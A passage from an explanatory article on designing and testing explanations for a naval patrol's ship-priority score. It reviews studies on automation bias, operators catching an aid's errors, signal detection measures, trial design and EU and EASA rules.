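The last line of the better version keeps the commander from subtracting 50 from 67 and expecting a score of 17 without the mismatch. The system has to run the model again with the mismatch removed to get the correct counterfactual score, which is 0.

**Explanations should cover the score, not the crew's motives.** "The identity mismatch raised the priority" is a fact about the model, whereas "The ship is hiding its identity" is a guess about the crew, who may not know that their transmitter is faulty.

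Senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they need to trace and reproduce explanations for reports and legal cases, so the researchers recommend recording the model version and the time with each explanation. This information belongs in the log, because a commander doesn't need to read it while deciding whether to send a boat.

### Fixed templates or a language model?

A program can produce the better version by filling in a template, which is a fixed phrase with blanks for the readings. The patrol tree has nine factors below the top, and each can count for or against a ship, so it needs 18 phrases. The only other text needed is a few headings for the comparisons and some labels for missing or old data. The commander can read every phrase before the system goes to sea and reject any that are unclear.

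A language model can instead write a new explanation each time from the contributions and readings. The sentences are smoother and can connect several facts, but nobody can approve them all in advance. The model might reverse a sign, leave out "not checked" or add a motive that isn't in the data. It might also describe the same facts differently from one minute to the next, and the commander could mistake the new wording for a change in the ship's behaviour.

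A GPT model wrote the reasons used in Rajhans's experiment. Each had to give an observation, then the reasoning, then a conclusion, in no more than three sentences. Participants judged alerts faster with these reasons than with any other form. This supports using short, structured text, and a template can provide the same structure. The experiment didn't include a template with the same facts, so we can't tell from it whether the language model's wording helped.

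In Rajhans's study, beginners sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust loosely structured prose. Rajhans nevertheless recommends written reasons as the main form for junior analysts, with a counterfactual if they want more. Giving beginners the counterfactual from the start would be safer, since they are less likely to know which fact to doubt.

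Fluent text can also make a wrong score harder to spot, because a language model can write a reason for either verdict, as ChatGPT did in the hotel experiment. Making the text more persuasive does not help an operator who has eight seconds.

Software can catch some of a language model's mistakes. It can compare every number, unit and factor name in the text with the calculation, check that the text correctly states whether each factor raised or lowered the score, and confirm that the warnings about missing data are present. If a check fails, the system shows the template instead. These checks won't reliably catch a misleading suggestion, such as "the crew appears to be avoiding detection", because it contains no number to compare. The writing and checking also have to finish before the operator needs the explanation.

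A fixed template is the better choice for live decisions. The designer can still use a language model to draft several versions of each of the 18 phrases, and the commander can choose the clearest ones while ashore.

Generated text is more promising for work that leaves time to check it. The second-tier analysts wanted an account that connects several alerts, and a template can't easily cover every sequence of events. After a watch, a language model could use the log to draft a report on how a ship changed its identity, sped up and headed for the shore. An officer could compare each sentence with the recorded readings before anyone relies on the report.

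## Helping the operator notice a wrong priority

A contribution describes how the model calculated a score, so it can be accurate even when the score is wrong. Suppose two sports boats are racing home side by side, and the patrol's radar merges them into a single echo 60 metres long. One boat correctly broadcasts a length of 15 metres, so the system records an identity mismatch. The boat is fast and close to shore, and it scores 67, with +50 from the mismatch and +17 from its capability to escape. Both contributions accurately describe the calculation, but the score should be 0.

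### Which errors an explanation can reveal

| What is wrong | Patrol example | Can an explanation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The radar merges two boats into one echo | Yes, if it shows the observed value |
| An input is missing | Nobody has checked the ship for smuggling, and the model counts that as 0 | Yes, if it marks the gap |
| A weight or combination rule is wrong | The modeller typed min where the commander wanted max | Sometimes |
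| The model never receives a relevant fact | The ship is a ferry with a broken transmitter | No |

If the display shows "broadcast length 15 m, radar 60 m", anyone with binoculars can see that the radar's 60-metre ship is two small boats.

A wrong rule is noticeable in some cases but not in others. If the modeller typed min instead of max in the first term of the priority formula, a fast ship near the shore with an identity mismatch would score 33 instead of 67. The explanation would show 17 points each from the mismatch and the capability to escape, which wouldn't look odd. The same error would give a slow ship far from shore with the same mismatch a score of 0 instead of 33, and a commander who considers a mismatch suspicious in itself would probably object to the line "+0 Identity mismatch". Errors in learned models are sometimes more obvious. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld,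 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung as its reason.

The ferry's mismatch is real, but the model's inputs don't include the innocent reason for it, so no explanation of the calculation can contain it. Only a commander who has already heard about the transmitter will spot the error.

Errors that lower a score are harder to catch, because the ship drops down the list and nobody reads its explanation. For example, an unsuspected speedboat racing towards a beach scores 0, but it should score 67 if it is smuggling people.

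### An experiment with visible errors

Even when a display makes every error visible, people may not catch more of them. The best evidence is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 paper by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Each factor was weighted, and route conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's values.

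An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

They completed 100 missions with each of two displays, which were much like those in the experiments on choosing the level of detail. The fuller display showed the aid's sub-scores as bars. Above the bars were a symbol for each condition the aid had included and the amount it had added or subtracted.

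When the advice was wrong, the aid had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or made both errors on different conditions. A student could therefore find the mistake by comparing the bars with the map. If the aid had missed some rain, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but not above the bar. In 10% of the missions with correct advice, the bars also contained an error, but it was too small to change the answer. This stopped students from rejecting the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

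| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(One table in the original paper had the two acceptance rates the wrong way round, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) acknowledge in *Correction*.)

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in how often the students rejected wrong advice. In 100 missions, they rejected about four fewer good recommendations with the fuller display, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones, as they had with the basic display.

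The students got better at telling good advice from bad, which by itself should have improved both rates. But they also became more inclined to agree with the aid, which offset the gain in rejections.

These rates imply that students chose the right vehicle on about 86% of missions with the fuller display and 82% with the basic one. They had chosen correctly on about 83% of practice missions without the aid, when they had less experience. So the fuller display was usable in the sense defined earlier, since students made better decisions in less time, but it was no better than the basic one at protecting them from wrong advice.

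### Confidence labels

About half of the students also saw a label with each recommendation, stating that the aid was either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew from their training that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them on any measure, although they clearly paid attention to them:

| Label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision |
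|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 |

The labels made students more sceptical of some advice and less sceptical of the rest, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the fuller display more carefully, but they found no sign that it did.

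A 60% label is hard to use because accepting the advice is still more likely to be right than rejecting it, unless a check finds a problem. The paper contrasts this with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some did, and they rejected good advice as a result.

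Graded alarms, with levels such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high", have worked better than on-off alarms in experiments where people had a second task. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a percentage or as odds. A patrol commander always has other things to do, so the alarm studies may be closer to a commander's work.

Whatever its format, a confidence label only covers doubts that the system can calculate. The merged radar echo gives a clear reading and a clear mismatch, so the score would probably carry the highest confidence label. The students were least likely to reject wrong advice when it had that label.

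### What else changes how many errors people catch

Operators find it harder to catch an aid's mistakes when the aid is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared an aid that was right 65% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. A fuller display stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable aid, but not from accepting too much bad advice from the more reliable one. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display also helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid. This exception to the main finding is of little use to designers, since nobody would use a patrol score at sea if it were wrong a third of the time.

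Higher stakes can lead to more checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants could check the advice with a calculator but lost money by doing so. When a mistake would cost them more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. A fuller display reduced checking without making decisions more accurate, possibly because participants relied on it instead of checking. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way in one of their 2025 experiments, people did not use the advice more accurately.

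Gegoff and colleagues found that participants were better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate when the aid made no recommendation. But without one, their decisions were slower and less accurate, and extra information significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. Hiding the score would therefore be a poor way to make a commander more careful.

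Reminders don't seem to work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever people's trust was inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. This didn't improve their use of the advice, although a fuller display did.

Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of six of their group's experiments with the vehicle task. Across all six, the fuller display made people more likely to accept correct advice and better at telling good advice from bad. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, but did not make them significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. The combined result is stronger evidence than any one experiment, but it comes from one research group and one task. The four earlier experiments in the analysis all found that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad, so the analysis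 evidently leaves out a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which a fuller display made people worse at this and less likely to reject wrong advice.

A broader meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covered both normal operation and automation failures. As Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) summarise it in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but people also depended more on the automation. Studies of experts in realistic simulators have generally found benefits too, but those experts were often supervising a system and stepping in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

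### Why people don't check

Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the score is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patrol score in 20 is wrong, a check takes ten seconds and catches half the errors, and a wasted chase takes two hours. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 hours, or three minutes, which is far more than the ten seconds it takes. But a commander who checks every score will find an error only once in 40 checks on average, and most people would start skipping checks well before then.

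Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's suggestion against the benefit, though not always consciously. If so, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking easier. They tested this with mazes, asking participants to find which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

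In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. This fits their account, because a small maze is easy to solve without help, while tracing the highlighted path through a large one is much quicker than finding a way out.

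Listing the same path beside the maze as directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In the large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This account may explain why the fuller vehicle display didn't help students reject wrong advice. To find a missed condition, they had to compare the symbols on the map with those above the bars and notice that one wasn't there. That may have taken nearly as much effort as working out the answer themselves. Agreeing with the aid was easy, because a green border marked the vehicle it rated better on each capability. Nobody measured how long the checks took, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

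Fok and Weld make a stronger claim, that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. They reviewed 29 results and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The explanation let people verify the answer in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Most of the explanations in those 24 cases were highlights or lists of important factors, much like a list of contributions.

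The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Their standard is also higher than usability. An explanation can improve a commander's decisions without making the commander and the system together better than either alone.

They give two reasons why lists of factors rarely expose a wrong answer. The AI may be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, like the mismatch caused by the merged echo. It may also be right for a wrong reason, which leads someone who spots the flaw to reject a good answer. The harmless errors in the vehicle experiment created the same problem. On patrol, a false smuggling report about a slow ship far from shore shouldn't change the commander's decision if the ship also has an identity mismatch, because the score is 33 either way.

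A maze also has a correct exit, while a ship's priority is partly a judgement. The commander can verify a ship's length in seconds, but may not find out whether it carries drugs until a crew boards it. No measurement shows how much a second ground for suspicion should count. An explanation can therefore help the commander verify the facts behind a priority, but not the priority itself. Fok and Weld accept that partial verification can suffice if it saves enough effort.

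A ranking is even harder to verify. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest one. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, but showing the shortest paths to all three would. Nobody has tested this, but the same logic applies to a commander with one free boat. The commander can't tell from facts about the top ship alone whether it should get the boat ahead of the second ship, so the display should show the facts about both side by side.

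### Observed values beside computed ones

The maze experiments indirectly support putting readings beside contributions and drawing an identity mismatch on the chart. In those experiments, showing the path helped when it was highlighted on the maze but not when it was given as a list of directions beside it.

The radar's length reading is useful only if the commander can compare it with an independent source. A camera image next to the reading might expose a radar fault, but repeating the reading in three places won't.

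I doubt that showing observed values alone would solve the problem. The students in the vehicle experiment had both the original conditions and the aid's calculations on one screen and still missed more than a quarter of the errors. Placing the two values closer together on the display reduces the searching the operator has to do.

### Flags for missing inputs

Marking a mistake in the display is more effective than leaving a gap there. In an exploratory experiment with the large mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried two ways of making the AI's mistakes easier to see. The highlighted path stopped at a wall for 16 people and continued past it in blue for another 15. The people who saw the blue path never accepted a wrong suggestion. Those who saw the path stop did better than people with no explanation, but not clearly better than people who saw the ordinary path.

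The groups were tiny, and the blue path appeared only when the AI was wrong, so seeing it was almost enough to reveal the mistake. A flag for a missing input is a weaker signal because the score may still be right. If half the ships on the chart have a flag, the commander will soon stop noticing the flags.

The system should therefore flag a missing input only if it could change the decision, which the worst-case comparison described earlier can show. For the speedboat racing towards the beach, a finding of human smuggling would raise the score from 0 to 67. The list could show that boat as "0, or 67 if smuggling" and move it up to where the commander will see it. The commander could then also see what to check, which a label like "somewhat confident" would not show.

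### Evidence against the score

Sometimes the system already has data that casts doubt on the score. If the radar measured the sports boat at 15 metres until 14:10 and at 60 metres a minute later, something is wrong with the reading. Showing the operator one line, such as "Against: radar length was 15 m until 14:10", would probably do more to prevent a wasted chase than any breakdown of the 67 points.

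A display limited to contributions would have nothing to put on the "against" side, because every contribution to the sports boat's score is positive.

Several researchers recommend something similar. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. This might stop people from fixing on the first answer, but it takes more effort to use. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose that decision aids show "defeaters", philosophers' term for reasons to doubt a conclusion. They argue on ethical grounds that operators have a duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high, but they don't show that defeaters help people catch errors.

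Until somebody tests counterarguments on a priority score, designers should use them sparingly, because operators learn to skip a counterargument that always appears. The display should show the "against" line only when the system finds a specific conflict in its data that could change the action.

### A list of what the score leaves out

The system can't flag a fact it has no way to record, but the designer can at least list the kinds of facts that the score ignores. For the patrol, the list might read "Not in the score: radio traffic, known transmitter faults, events ashore". The commander may know about these things, and the list is a reminder to consider them before sending a boat.

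The closest evidence comes from a simulated task about avoiding collisions at sea. Pharmer and colleagues told participants beforehand which features an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. People who received this information followed the aid more and performed better. But the researchers didn't tell them what the aid left out, and when a priority score is wrong, the commander needs to follow it less. The benefit of listing omissions is therefore still a guess, though it would be easy to try.

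The list rarely changes, so the commander can learn it ashore and needs only a short reminder on the screen. The reminder should still be specific, because a general warning such as "The score may not reflect all relevant information" is true of every score and doesn't prompt anyone to check anything.

A commander who overrides a score should also be able to record the reason in a few taps. If the commander marks the ferry's transmitter as broken, the next watch can see "Known transmitter fault" beside the mismatch, and an officer who doesn't know the ferry won't send a boat after it.

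## Testing the explanation and judging it fit for use

Most of the experiments behind the advice so far used students or online volunteers, often on made-up tasks. A patrol therefore needs its own test before it relies on an explanation. The test should show whether commanders working at the pace they do at sea make better decisions with the explanation than with the score alone.

### Setting up the test

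For the patrol, a test could run like this:

1. Recruit 12 officers who command patrols or soon will.
2. Replay 200 ships from past patrols. Two experienced commanders who aren't taking part agree beforehand on whether each ship deserved a boat.
3. Choose the ships so that the score gives wrong advice for 50 of them. About half of the wrong scores should be too high and half too low.
4. Show each officer 100 ships with the score alone and 100 with the score and its explanation, including 25 wrong scores each time. Half the officers start with each display, and each ship appears equally often in both.
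5. Enforce the real deadline, and add the radio calls and interruptions of a busy watch.
6. Record whether the officer follows the score's advice (to send a boat or hold it back) and how long the decision takes.

Rajhans took similar precautions in the security experiment described earlier. Two senior analysts confirmed the right answer for each alert, and the order of the displays rotated so that practice and tiredness affected them all equally.

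Officers need access to the same readings in both conditions. If the explanation includes "radar 60 m" and the other screen shows no radar length, the test measures the value of the reading, and the patrol could provide that reading without an explanation.

The wrong scores should come from realistic faults. To test the merged radar echo, the designer feeds the 60-metre reading into the model and lets it calculate the score and explanation as it would at sea. An explanation written by hand for a wrong score may contain clues the real system would never give.

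A short trial run helps to set the right pace. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants had 15 minutes for each block of five warnings about software flaws. Only one person finished both blocks, and the experiment collected 124 of the 240 possible decisions. A deadline for each ship avoids missing decisions like these, because a late answer then counts as a result.

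### Why accuracy isn't enough

Here is an invented result for one officer, who judged 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations with each display:

| | Score alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 92% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% |
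| Sensitivity (d') | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Agreement bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.58 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 decisions that were right. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the officer accepted, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the officer rejected.

The explanation raised accuracy by nine percentage points, but the officer didn't catch any more errors. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the explanation protects the patrol from wrong scores. Accuracy is also misleading because an officer who accepted every recommendation without looking would get 75%, the same as the officer who caught 15 errors with the score alone.

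The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to agree. It assumes that each recommendation gives the officer an impression of how sound it is. These impressions follow a bell curve, and correct advice seems sounder on average. The officer accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough to exceed a personal cut-off.

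**Sensitivity (d')** is the distance between the officer's average impressions of correct and wrong advice, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the officer can't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

**Agreement bias (c)** is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative value means the officer tends to accept advice.

The formulas are:

```
H  = share of correct advice accepted
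F  = share of wrong advice accepted = 1 − correct rejection rate

d' = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −( z(H) + z(F) ) / 2
```

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its middle. Spreadsheets can calculate it with a built-in function, often called NORM.S.INV. For this officer:

```
Score alone:       H = 60/75 = 0.80    z(H) =  0.842
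                   F = 10/25 = 0.40    z(F) = −0.253
                   d' = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.10
                   c  = −(0.842 − 0.253) / 2 = −0.29

With explanation:  H = 69/75 = 0.92    z(H) =  1.405
                   F = 10/25 = 0.40    z(F) = −0.253
                   d' = 1.405 + 0.253 = 1.66
                   c  = −(1.405 − 0.253) / 2 = −0.58
```

As in the laboratory vehicle studies, the officer's greater readiness to agree cancelled out the gain in sensitivity where the advice was wrong.

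By the same formulas, if the bias had stayed at −0.29 while sensitivity rose to 1.66, the officer would have accepted about 65 of the correct recommendations and rejected nearly 18 of the wrong ones. Accuracy would have been 83% instead of the 84% in the table, but the officer would have caught two or three more errors. This result is better if following wrong advice does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

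A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, so *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* applies a standard correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of correct or wrong recommendations. This correction can mislead in extreme cases. It gives the officer who accepts everything a d' of 0.42, even though that officer isn't distinguishing good advice from bad, so the test report should always include the raw counts.

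### How many wrong scores are enough?

Twenty-five wrong scores per display are far too few to draw a conclusion about one officer. The officer caught 15 with each display, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +27 percentage points, so the explanation could have helped or harmed a lot. With 12 officers, there are 300 wrong scores per display, and the interval narrows to about 8 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

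At sea, perhaps one score in 20 is wrong. A test with that error rate would need 6,000 ships per display to include 300 wrong scores. Raising the error rate to one in four makes the test feasible but also makes officers more suspicious than they would be on patrol, so the test probably overstates how many errors they would catch there. The test still compares the two displays fairly if suspicion affects the results for both equally.

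A test with more participants can show each of them fewer errors. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional security analysts to sort 25 reported emails each into malicious and harmless. The AI's verdict was wrong for only two emails in each set, one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless. Bono created each error by reversing a correct verdict and adding a plausible reason taken from a similar email. Few patrols could recruit 167 commanders, but several patrols that use the same score could pool their results.

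### Explanations on real review work

Three studies compared an explanation with the score alone on tasks that resemble alert review. The explanations were flat contributions, and none of the studies found a clear benefit from them.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 159 people, mostly students, to judge whether a model's alerts were correct. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates decided whether a person flagged as a high earner made more than $50,000 a year. They answered once after seeing the person's details and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP contributions.

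The students were right 59% of the time before they saw the contributions and 61% afterwards. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but a small experiment can miss a real difference. So Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference big enough to matter. It ruled out any change of five percentage points or more in either direction. A patrol should use this kind of test before claiming that an explanation does no harm.

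In the second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about which school students would pass mathematics. Again, contributions made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, but they changed what people thought about. For one student, 11 of the 29 people who saw the contributions mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Asking operators which facts they considered can therefore show that an explanation influenced them, but it can't show that the explanation helped.

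These participants weren't expert reviewers, and they judged only positive predictions, so they couldn't catch cases the model had wrongly ignored. The next two studies used professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three fraud analysts real online purchases to accept or decline. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also a fraud score, and finally the score with its six largest contributions. The contributions came from one of three methods, SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter.

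Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and stricter conditions. In the first study, half of the purchases were fraudulent. The repeat kept the actual rate of 15% and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. It also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

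| Display | Accuracy, first study | Seconds, first study | Accuracy, repeat | Seconds, repeat | Revenue lost, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| With score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
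| With score and random features | n/a | n/a | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With score and irrelevant features | n/a | n/a | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first study, accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when the score appeared, and rose to between 57% and 60% with explanations. That rise wasn't statistically significant and disappeared in the repeat, so it isn't good evidence that explanations undo the harm done by the score.

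In the repeat, the score alone made analysts faster and more accurate. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The times include ten minutes for every purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts did this less often when they had the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved.

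The shop cares about revenue, so the last column shows how much it lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase value, and a wrongly blocked sale as a loss of 0.8 times. The score raised accuracy mainly by reducing wrongly blocked sales, so it saved little money. A patrol could similarly give one weight to a wasted chase and another to a smuggler who gets away.

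Analysts were more confident in their decisions when they had explanations, although they were no better at the task. They said they were certain in 36% of cases with LIME and 24% with the score alone. A patrol that evaluated LIME only by asking officers how confident they felt would therefore have approved it.

The repeat has weaknesses of its own:

- It had only three analysts, who were all that the organisation employed for this work.
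- The displays came one after another, so practice may have affected the results. SHAP was the first explanation that analysts saw, and the placebos came last, when they had probably learned to ignore explanations.
- Each display covered 500 purchases, or only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with the real explanations, a difference that could be chance but would be serious if it were real.
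- One analyst found the test less stressful than normal work because it allowed more time per purchase.

Both fraud studies also left out the cases where the model's confidence was highest, because the shop accepts or declines those automatically. Explanations might be more useful when the model is wrong with high confidence.

A placebo explanation is worth including in the patrol's test if there are enough officers for a third group. An explanation may help simply because it makes people pause, and in that case a reminder to pause would be easier to provide. But placebos don't always work as well as real explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who solved puzzles with useful explanations kept up their scores from practice to testing, while scores dropped for people who got empty explanations or none.

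None of these experiments used tree-respecting contributions, and Labreuche and Fossier left tests with users to future work. The patrol could compare tree-respecting contributions with plain Shapley values on ships where the two methods give different main reasons. The test should also put a commander and a governor on the phone with explanations at different levels of detail, and measure how long they take to agree on a decision and how often they misunderstand each other. The tree-respecting method ought to help in both situations.

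### Trials of complete systems

Larger trials have shown professionals scores and reasons, but they tested whole systems. In Bono's experiment, 52 analysts worked without AI on a randomly ordered queue. Another 59 had a queue that listed the emails the AI judged malicious first, but they didn't know an AI had sorted it. A further 56 had the sorted queue and could see each verdict, a short reason and the AI's typical accuracy.

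Analysts with the full system found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that the AI closes every email it labels harmless. About 83% of this gain came from having fewer emails to read, and the other 17% came from seeing the verdicts and reasons. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the system.

The next table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the AI. Analysts in the "No AI" column never saw the AI's verdict, so that column shows how often analysts would have agreed with it anyway.

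| The AI's verdict | No AI | Verdict and reason shown |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, wrong | 17% | 46% |

The AI's advice had no clear effect on how analysts judged emails it called malicious. But when it called a malicious email harmless, analysts missed the threat almost three times as often as they did without AI. Averaging both kinds of error would have partly hidden this, so the patrol should report scores that are too high and too low separately.

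Bono concludes that people add little by checking emails the AI labels harmless, because they tend to agree with it, and recommends closing those emails automatically. But in the same data, analysts who didn't see the AI's verdict caught 83% of the threats it had missed, so an independent check can be valuable. Checking everything would take too much time, but a patrol could regularly show its commander a few low-ranked ships without their scores.

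This experiment can't show what effect the reasons had, because every verdict came with one. Hospital studies have the same problem. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a tool that recommends a triage level from 1 to 5 to emergency nurses and gives a reason in words, based on SHAP values. They compared 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each introduced the tool.

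Nurses assigned 35% of patients to the two least urgent levels, up from 24%, and the typical visit became 19 minutes shorter. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. Nurses received the score and its reason together, so the study can't separate their effects, and the before-and-after comparison may also reflect other changes in the hospitals. Several of the researchers work for Danaher or Radiometer, both medical technology companies.

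*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 18,000 adult patients between an AI-supported triage system and two traditional ones. The complication rate was 4.4% with the AI-supported system and 10.3% with one of the traditional systems. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but the trial compared entire triage systems, so it can't show that an explanation caused the difference.

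Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a similar gap in a well-known study of surgery. Five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a risk score and SHAP explanations than with their own judgement alone. The study had no group that saw only the score, so the score alone may explain the improvement.

For sepsis, the evidence is even further removed from clinical practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 64 studies of intensive care models that used an explanation method, most often SHAP. Few connected the explanation to clinicians' actions or to use in live care.

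Unlike the hospital studies, the experiments by Weerts, Jesus and Amarasinghe separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. They give little reason to expect that adding a list of flat contributions will improve decisions.

### What European rules require

An explanation can be tested against the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition of explainability, quoted in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025). The definition requires an AI application to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". EASA distinguishes explanations for the people who operate a system from explanations for its developers and auditors, so a patrol's scoring formulas could satisfy auditors without adequately explaining the scores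 to its commander.

The definition doesn't specify how much detail is appropriate, which depends on what the operator is doing. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers about 11 possible reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight needed one to write a report, and seven needed one to explain a decision to a supervisor. A designer should test the live display and the after-watch log separately because they serve different purposes.

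Aviation research hasn't found the right level of detail either. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project in which controllers saw the AI's solution as a simple line, as a diagram of the possible solutions, or as a diagram with text. The amount of explanation had no clear effect. In another project, controllers complained that SHAP and two similar tools explained take-off delays with factors that had little operational relevance.

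The EU AI Act covers more fields and sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much and decide not to follow it.

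The Act's high-risk uses include dispatching emergency services, prioritising emergency calls and triaging patients in emergency care. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a naval patrol's score, but a civilian coastguard couldn't rely on the military exclusion. The Act's introduction also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple points chart may not count as AI.

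The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Neither EASA's definition nor these two articles set a minimum correct rejection rate or a maximum reading time. The US FDA does ask whether a professional has time to review the basis for urgent advice. In Europe, a designer has to turn phrases like "appropriate timing" into numerical limits, and should do so before the test so that the results can't influence the choice of limits.

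### An acceptance checklist

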